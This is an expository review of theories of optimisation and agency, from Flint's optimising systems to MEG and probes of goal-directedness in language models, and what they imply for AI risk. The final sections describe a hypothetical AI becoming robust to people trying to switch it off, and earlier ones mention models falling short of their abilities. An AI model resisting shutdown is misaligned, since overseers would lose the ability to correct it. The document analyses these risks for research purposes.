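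A system's state can carry information about its environment without the system sensing anything. A street lamp on a well-set timer has no light sensor, but it comes on when it gets dark, so its state carries information about the light outside. This works because the lamp and the darkness both depend on the time of day, and whoever set the timer knew when the sun would set. During a week of permanent daylight, the lamp would still come on at the usual time.

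The timer also shows that there are two kinds of information to look for. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem concerns the environment's current state, and only over a single step. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much a policy reveals about the rules by which the environment changes. They consider an environment with *n* states and *m* possible actions in each, and treat all possible transition probabilities as equally likely beforehand. A deterministic policy that maximises a reward then conveys exactly

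*n* log₂ *m* bits

about the environment's dynamics, as long as the reward is not the same everywhere.

The formula follows from symmetry. Swapping the names of the actions in any state produces an equally likely environment, so each of the *mⁿ* possible policies is equally likely to be the best one. With 10 states and 4 actions, learning which policy is best provides 20 bits of information about the environment, exactly the number of bits needed to write the policy down.

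But such a policy could be a table with ten entries, each naming an action. The table would contain no predictions and no way to work out new actions if the reward changed. Its 20 bits show that the process that produced it was sensitive to the environment's rules. That process might have been a programmer's calculation or many generations of selection, and it may have ended long before anyone used the table.

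The ability to pursue many different goals is stronger evidence that a system has information about its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that any agent able to generalise across multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They show how to extract this model from the agent's policy. An observer can compare what the agent does for many goals and work out how likely each action is to lead to each result. They also show that better performance or more complex goals require a more accurate model. A table for one goal, by contrast, needs to record only the best action for that goal.

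Of these results, this one comes closest to what people usually mean by a model of the world. However, because Richens and colleagues extract the model from the policy alone, they would get the same model from any two systems that behaved identically for every goal, even if one planned using stored predictions and the other looked up its responses in a table. In practice, the table would soon become too large to build, which is a good reason to expect something more compact inside a general agent. That reason depends on limits of memory and training, and the theorem alone does not show how the agent organises its knowledge.

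Changing what a system can do can reveal more about how it works than watching it alone. Suppose a machine reliably solves a Rubik's cube, and an experimenter stops it from turning one face clockwise. Three anticlockwise turns have the same effect as one clockwise turn, so a machine that could use this fact would still solve every cube, but in more moves. If the machine gets stuck, it was probably relying on particular sequences of moves. An observer who had watched it only under the original rules could not have told which kind of machine it was.

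## Whether optimisation needs an agent

A machine that solves a Rubik's cube is easy to distinguish from the cube, so it seems natural to say that the machine does the optimising. A growing tree or a ball rolling into a valley has no obvious division between an optimiser and the thing it optimises. Some researchers conclude that optimisation belongs to whole systems and that agents are only one kind of system that does it. Others reply that a definition covering both a ball and a person leaves out what makes agents worth studying.

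### Looking for the part that optimises

Filan used the human liver to challenge Yudkowsky's definition. A working person's liver makes a high bank balance far more likely, because they would have to stop earning if it failed, but it seems absurd to call the liver an optimiser whose goal is money. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint answers that the person and the surrounding economy together form an optimising system, because the person can overcome many obstacles to earning. The liver is a necessary part of that system, and in Flint's view there is no further fact about whether it is the part that optimises.

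Flint compares asking which part of a system is the optimiser to asking which part of a star and its planet is doing the orbiting. A car can't move without its fuel pump, but it would be odd to ask whether the pump is what really moves the car. Flint recommends asking only whether the whole system is an optimising system, and warns that the question "is X an optimiser?" will not always have an answer.

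Dovetail agrees that agents are a special case of optimisation, distinguished by "trying" to bring about their effects, but is more hopeful about finding the part of a system responsible for the optimisation. Its page *Optimizer* proposes a test for systems whose states are spread out in space. If two states differ only in one region, and the system optimises from one but not the other, that is good evidence that the region is an optimiser.

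Suppose a fence blocks a ball's path into a valley, and a robot stands beside it. The robot lifts the ball over the fence if its battery is charged, but if the battery is flat, it does nothing and the ball stays where it is. The two states differ only inside the robot, so under the test, the robot gets credit. Without the fence, the ball would reach the bottom either way, and the robot would get no credit.

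The test's result is less clear-cut for a tree. Replacing a seed with a pebble prevents a tree from growing, so the place where the seed was gets credit. Once the tree is established, removing any one branch doesn't affect whether it reaches full size, so no branch gets credit. But the soil does get credit, because poisoning it would kill the tree.

An ordinary bottle cap does not count as optimising, because stray water does not collect in the bottle whether or not the cap is on. A powered one-way cap would count, since stray water collects in the bottle only when the cap is there.

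The liver, however, passes the test. If two people differ only in that one has a failed liver, only the other goes on earning. The test finds parts that make a difference, and these include fuel pumps and livers. *Optimizer* also acknowledges a problem with combinations of parts. Suppose a robot runs only when exactly one of its two switches is on, and both are now off. Each switch is an optimiser by this test because turning it on alone starts the robot, but the pair is not, because turning on both leaves the robot idle.

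*Optimizer* notes that a region may stop optimising when someone moves it elsewhere. This suggests a way to distinguish the robot from the liver. A robot moved to another valley would still try to get balls to the bottom, so its target would move with it, whereas a liver transplanted into another person would support whatever that person was trying to do. Flint comes close to this idea when he suggests that retargetability may point to something like an agent. So although Flint is right that many parts are jointly necessary, it doesn't follow that they all contribute in the same way.

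### The black hole

In a comment on Flint's essay, Ngo asked whether adding a big black hole to the middle of a galaxy makes the galaxy a system that optimises for having a really big black hole there. He credited the example to Ramana Kumar.

Flint replied that a black hole does count as an optimising system. Even placing a large planet near several smaller ones would create an optimising system, provided that the smaller ones eventually fell into the large one. The black hole's basin includes only matter that loses enough of its orbital motion to fall in, because a distant star can orbit a black hole indefinitely, just as a planet orbits a star.

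Flint compared the black hole to a ball rolling down a hill. Neither seems alive or responds meaningfully to obstacles, so he conceded that his definition was not yet a good definition of agency. Another reader was more comfortable with the result, and found it natural to picture black holes, living things and AI systems as forces competing to control the future.

Finding the responsible part does not exclude the black hole. Matter stops falling in if we take the black hole away, and the target moves with the black hole if we put it in another galaxy. A definition of optimisation that excludes this case needs a condition on how a system reaches its target.

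### Learning, planning and search

In a review of Flint's essay, Kosoy describes agency as optimisation plus learning. An optimising system may be able to steer only one universe towards a target, whereas an agent can steer any universe in a class without knowing in advance which one it is in. Kosoy regards this idea as the basis of the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and of Yudkowsky's description of intelligence as working across domains.

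Suppose someone rewires a room's heating so that every correction works backwards. A proportional controller that used to remove half the error at each step now increases it by half, so an error of 10 degrees grows to 15, 22.5 and 33.75. A second controller reverses its corrections whenever the error has grown since the last step. After the rewiring, its error goes from 10 to 15, then falls to 7.5 and 3.75. This controller succeeds with either wiring, so it learns, in Kosoy's sense, to a very small degree. It has to obtain information from its environment, as does a policy that beats the blind limit in the Touchette–Lloyd theorem.

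Flint's terms can describe the difference between the two controllers if the wiring is part of the system's state. The second controller's basin then includes both kinds of wiring, while the first's includes only one. Learning amounts to having a basin that is broad across the conditions that determine what a system's actions do. Kosoy's condition therefore adds to Flint's definition more than it contradicts it. It excludes the ball and the black hole, but it doesn't specify how many environments a system must handle.

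Ngo wanted to define optimisation by the computation a system performs instead of by its outcomes. He first proposed that an agent is an optimiser if it uses abstraction to plan towards a goal. This definition excludes natural selection, and he expected to have to broaden it. He thought a vague definition of the right concept would still be better than a precise definition of the wrong one.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) had defined an optimiser more precisely, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well against an objective that it explicitly represents. A chess program that compares possible continuations is an optimiser in this sense, but a tree, a thermostat and a black hole are not. A program that solves an equation directly by formula is not an optimiser either, even though it finds the exact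 answer.

This definition distinguishes a machine that searches for its answers from a lookup table that gives the same ones, which matters if someone changes the objective. But to apply it, researchers have to recognise a search and an objective inside a system, which may be hard if nobody designed its parts separately. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disliked the definition and preferred a looser one, which requires only that running a trained model performs a computation that does reasoning.

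*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) also defines an agent by its internal workings. It describes a system at two levels, a detailed physical one and a coarser one with its own dynamics, and the defining feature of an agent is that the coarser level triggers its acts, rather than that it searches. On this account, converging on a target would not by itself make something an agent.

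### The intentional stance

According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps an observer predict its behaviour. We can predict what a chess computer will do from the physics of its circuits, from its design, or by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. Dennett called the last method the intentional stance.

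We can predict where a ball will roll in a valley from gravity and the slope, so supposing that it wants to reach the bottom adds nothing to our predictions. The same is true of the black hole. Hardly anyone could follow the chess computer's circuits, but a person who knows the game can predict that the computer will take an undefended queen.

*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) treats agency as a matter of degree. An AI system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of mental states such as beliefs and goals, and we may be more inclined to ascribe agency to systems that adapt robustly across many environments. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) goes further, arguing that if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of such a description is at least good evidence that the system really is an intentional agent.

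The description "it is trying to win" is more useful to some observers of a chess computer than to others, but its accuracy in predicting moves is the same for all of them. Someone with unlimited time could work out every move from the circuits without referring to goals. Their calculations would still contain a pattern, because the computer takes undefended queens in millions of positions, each with different electrical activity. The description captures what those cases have in common.

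### Whether a system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns a related idea of Dennett's, that reasons move agents to act, into an experimental test. It defines agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

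Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Moving the cheese so that it is usually on the left reverses these figures, and so does changing the ice so that the mouse slips three-quarters of the time. A mouse that wants the cheese will switch direction in both cases once it has had enough trials to notice the change.

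The experimenter can also find out whether the mouse wants the cheese or just wants to be on a particular square. To do this, the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting the cheese independent of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, experiments of this kind correctly identify all the decisions and goals in a system. The assumptions are strong. One is that every agent responds optimally to every change the experimenter makes.

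A thermostat fails the test because, if someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Similarly, a policy that no longer changes after reinforcement learning is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple systems often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

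In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *discovering agents*, a reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. The reply was that reflexes would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so a reflex reflects a decision by evolution, just as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. The same reply suggested a further category of "proper agents", which adapt by themselves. People would qualify, since they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but ants probably wouldn't. This category seems more useful for predicting what a system will do next, because an installed thermostat that cools a cold room will keep doing so even if its designers would have built it differently for those conditions.

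The test also depends on dividing a system's variables into events, such as where the mouse goes on one occasion, and the rules that govern them, such as how slippery the ice is. The reader doubted that there is an objectively right way to divide a physical system like this. Another commenter, Roman Leventov, pointed out that reflective agents can change their whole policy after a single event. According to the replies, the method does rely on such a division, but repeated trials supply a natural one, in which whatever stays the same between trials is part of the rules.

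### Scoring behaviour against a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which scores how well a goal predicts behaviour. MEG gives a number instead of a yes-or-no answer, and it doesn't require anyone to separate events from rules.

Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction based on wanting cheese gives a probability of 0.8 to moving towards it. In bits, the average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual move is

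0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = −0.72,

compared with −1 for a random guess. The MEG score is the difference, 0.28 bits. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which give 0.19.) A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, the highest possible score for one choice between two options. Longer tasks allow higher scores because they provide more evidence.

The score depends heavily on what the observer measures. Suppose the rock in the pipe could have been any of eight sizes, and only one would block the water. If we treat the rock's size as a decision, it is the only one that stops the flow, so the rock gets the maximum score of 3 bits. Now suppose the pipe is equally likely to have any of eight widths, each of which needs a different size of rock. The same rock blocks the pipe one time in eight, no more often than a rock of random size would, and its score falls to 0. Testing behaviour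 in varied conditions therefore brings MEG's result close to the conclusion of Kenton and colleagues. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* mentions scoring behaviour under deliberate interventions as a possible extension.

It is also hard to distinguish means from ends using MEG. If a mouse can affect whether it gets the cheese only through the square it reaches, then its score for reaching particular squares must be at least as high as its score for getting the cheese. The experiment with the ice can separate the means from the end because it changes the connection between them.

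*Measuring Goal-Directedness* compares policies in a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge, each optimal for a goal region of a different size. When the region grew from one square to four, the goal-directedness score for the actual goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since more policies could reach it by accident. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it appeared to pursue a narrower goal than the one it was optimal for.

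### Whether there is a fact of the matter

Any deterministic policy gets the maximum MEG score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. An observer can avoid this trivial result by leaving the system's own actions out of the goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a much more general result in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. They consider only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, and pair the system with an environment in which some event counts as success. They show that a system is deterministic if and only if its behaviour is the only optimal one for some goal in some environment.

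For any deterministic system, we can invent an environment that rewards exactly its responses, so its behaviour is the only best one there. A system that sometimes chooses at random between two options would do at least as well by always taking the better one, so its random behaviour can't be the only best one in any environment.

The second argument fails if memory is limited. Suppose a driver has to go straight on at one junction and turn at the next, but the junctions look identical and the driver can't remember having passed the first. Always turning and always going straight on both fail. Tossing a coin at each junction succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best such a driver can do.

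The theorem implies that a stone that never moves is uniquely optimal for the goal of staying still. McGregor and colleagues regard the intentional stance as optional, and say their work casts doubt on whether we can, in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for some task. The theorem does show that being optimal for *some* goal is too weak a condition to separate them. But we can construct the goal in the proof only if we already know all of the system's responses. "It is trying to win at chess" is a far shorter description that lets us predict responses we haven't yet seen, so the theorem does little to undermine Dennett's criterion of usefulness.

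Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude more boldly that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Several of their objections concern MEG. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse looking for cheese may behave no differently from one wandering at random. If the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every policy is optimal for reaching the black hole.

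These cases do not seem to be a problem for MEG. When every policy does equally well, assuming that the system wants the outcome does not help predict its behaviour, so every policy scores 0. The mouse might still want to reach the black hole, but its movements could not be evidence of that. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* warns that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

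Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. An experimenter can swap the cheese for something else, but each test leaves other possibilities open, such as whether the mouse would still come if it couldn't eat the cheese until tomorrow. Rajcic and Søgaard also note that the calculations become intractable when two mice respond to each other's choices. This is a practical limit, whereas the difficulty of specifying the goal affects what the measurement means. Even so, an experimenter can have strong evidence that a mouse isn't moving at random without knowing exactly which goal it has.

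### Looking inside a language model

A system that fails to reach a goal may be unable to reach it or may not be pursuing it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates these cases by testing a model on parts of a task, then predicting how well it would do on the whole task if it made full use of those abilities. If the predicted success rate is 90 per cent and the model achieves only 60, the shortfall suggests that it isn't fully using its abilities. Most of the models tested in early 2025 performed below their predicted level.

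Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests of a language model with an examination of its internal activity. They gave the model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. It made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

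The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model picked it up in 67 per cent of runs.

We can't tell from these movements alone whether the model had acquired a goal of collecting keys or had wrongly inferred that it would need a key. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained probes, small programs that try to read particular information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered plans several moves long and a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so a move that was wrong on the real grid could have been reasonable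 on the map. After the model had reasoned in text, its internal activity contained less information about the layout and more about the next move.

This is better evidence of a represented goal than the behaviour alone, but a probe can find information that a system doesn't use. A stronger experiment would change the goal position encoded in the model's internal activity and test whether the model went to the new position. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work on a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, which found that the model's internal representation of the board affected its predictions.

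### Disagreements about words and about systems

Some of these disputes would disappear if everyone chose different words for different properties. Flint and Ngo agree about what a black hole does, and no experiment would settle whether to call it optimisation. Several familiar examples show how far the main criteria differ:

| System | Converges on a target (Flint) | Adapts by itself if its actions have new effects (Kenton and colleagues) | Searches against a represented objective (Hubinger and co-authors) |
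|---|---|---|---|
| Rock blocking a pipe | No | No | No |
| Black hole | Yes, for matter that falls in | No | No |
| Room with a thermostat | Yes | No | No |
| Controller that reverses when the error grows | Yes | Yes, for reversed wiring | No |
| Square-root program | Yes | No | Arguably |
| Robot that plans how to move a ball | Yes | Yes, if it notices the change | Yes |

The columns measure different things, so a "yes" in one doesn't contradict a "no" in another. In a short forum exchange, *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, one participant suggests that things are more "optimizer-like" the more reliably they reach a target from different starting conditions and past different obstacles. By that standard, AlphaGo, which always plays to win at Go, is more of an optimiser than a raw language model, which may do something completely different if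 someone changes its prompt. This comparison treats the prompt as a disturbance. If the prompt instead sets the target, as the dial on a thermostat sets the temperature, then the model's response to a new prompt is evidence of retargetability rather than a failure to converge.

Other disagreements are factual. People who agree on all the definitions could still disagree about whether a particular language model contains a search against a stored objective, or whether anything can reach its targets in a wide range of unfamiliar environments without learning or planning. The second question underlies much of the disagreement about what Flint's definition implies for AI.

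### Optimising systems and the risks of AI

*Defining optimization* explains that a definition matters because the danger from powerful AI systems comes from their ability to optimise their environment strongly. Flint places optimising systems between the broader category of AI services and the narrower one of goal-directed agents. The term "AI services" comes from Eric Drexler, who argued that intelligent systems need not be goal-directed agents. A program that identifies faces is an AI service, but it doesn't converge on anything. A tree is an optimising system but not a goal-directed agent, and a robot that moves a ball to a chosen place is both. Flint thinks optimising systems deserve special attention because they could reshape the world.

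Kosoy objected that Flint's example of the middle category, a tree, isn't an AI system, and asked for one that is. The square-root program is a computer program that converges without being an agent in Kosoy's sense, but nobody considers it dangerous. More importantly, Kosoy claimed that no separate class of powerful AI systems exists between agents and non-agents. In Kosoy's view, systems that nobody designed as agents may still be dangerous, because agency can arise in them and is hard to avoid once they are powerful enough. If Kosoy is right, the middle category is real but contains little that matters for AI safety.

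Flint also draws on *Embedded Agency*, in which Demski and Garrabrant describe the problems with treating an agent as separate from its environment. An agent that affects the world only through its chosen actions can't easily reason about improving its own thinking, which is also part of the world. It also has trouble considering what would happen if it acted differently, because it may discover that physical laws determine what it will do. Flint hopes to avoid these problems by starting from whole systems. Kosoy replies that this leaves out learning, and that the hard part is defining learning without separating the learner from the world.

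In a comment on Flint's essay, Shah shows that much of the usual argument about AI risk can be made without referring to inner goals. Shah defines a task as an environment together with a target set. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment produces an optimising system for that target. The object's performance depends on how quickly the system reaches the target and how much disturbance the system can withstand. Its generality depends on how many different tasks it can solve and how well.

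The argument is that people will build increasingly general AI systems because these are economically useful. The systems will also become more robust to disturbances, which may include people trying to switch them off. Eventually, an AI system may form a strong optimising system for a target that nobody wanted. This argument does not require the AI to want anything. Shah noted that the definitions are flawed because an accounting program also solves a task when a person uses it. One possible fix is to require the combined system to withstand changes in the person's behaviour too.

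However, Shah could not express intent alignment, the property of an AI that is trying to do what its operator wants, because Shah's definitions were based only on results. Suppose one medical program gives a patient the wrong drug because it misread a test result, and another does so to harm the patient. The result is the same in both cases, since the patient fails to recover. Flint suggested that a well-intentioned AI might be one that succeeds in a large set of benign environments but can fail when something unlikely goes wrong. He doubted that this captured the idea, which he thought was about looking inside the AI and understanding its goals.

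Conversely, a system may have an ability that its behaviour doesn't show. Shah points out that he might be capable of locking puppies in cages but wouldn't do it, so someone who looked only at his behaviour could not tell that he was capable of it. The same is true of an AI that could do something harmful but isn't trying to.

Kosoy thought that a theory of risk based on optimisation alone would cover far too much. Bacteria optimise for infection, so pandemics would count as the same kind of risk as AI. So would runaway global warming, and a collapse of the vacuum that a particle accelerator might set off and that would spread through space. These dangers need very different solutions. A vaccine can work against one strain of bacteria, but no similar measure would work against a system that can find new ways round whatever people try.

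The objection applies more to Flint's bare definition than to Shah's argument, which depends on generality, because a bacterium solves very few tasks. Learning doesn't separate the cases perfectly either, because a population of bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug its ancestors never encountered. But this takes many generations, and most of the bacteria die along the way, whereas an AI system might change its approach within a single attempt. People have time to develop a second drug while resistance spreads, but they might not get a second chance to switch off a machine that has learned to stop them.
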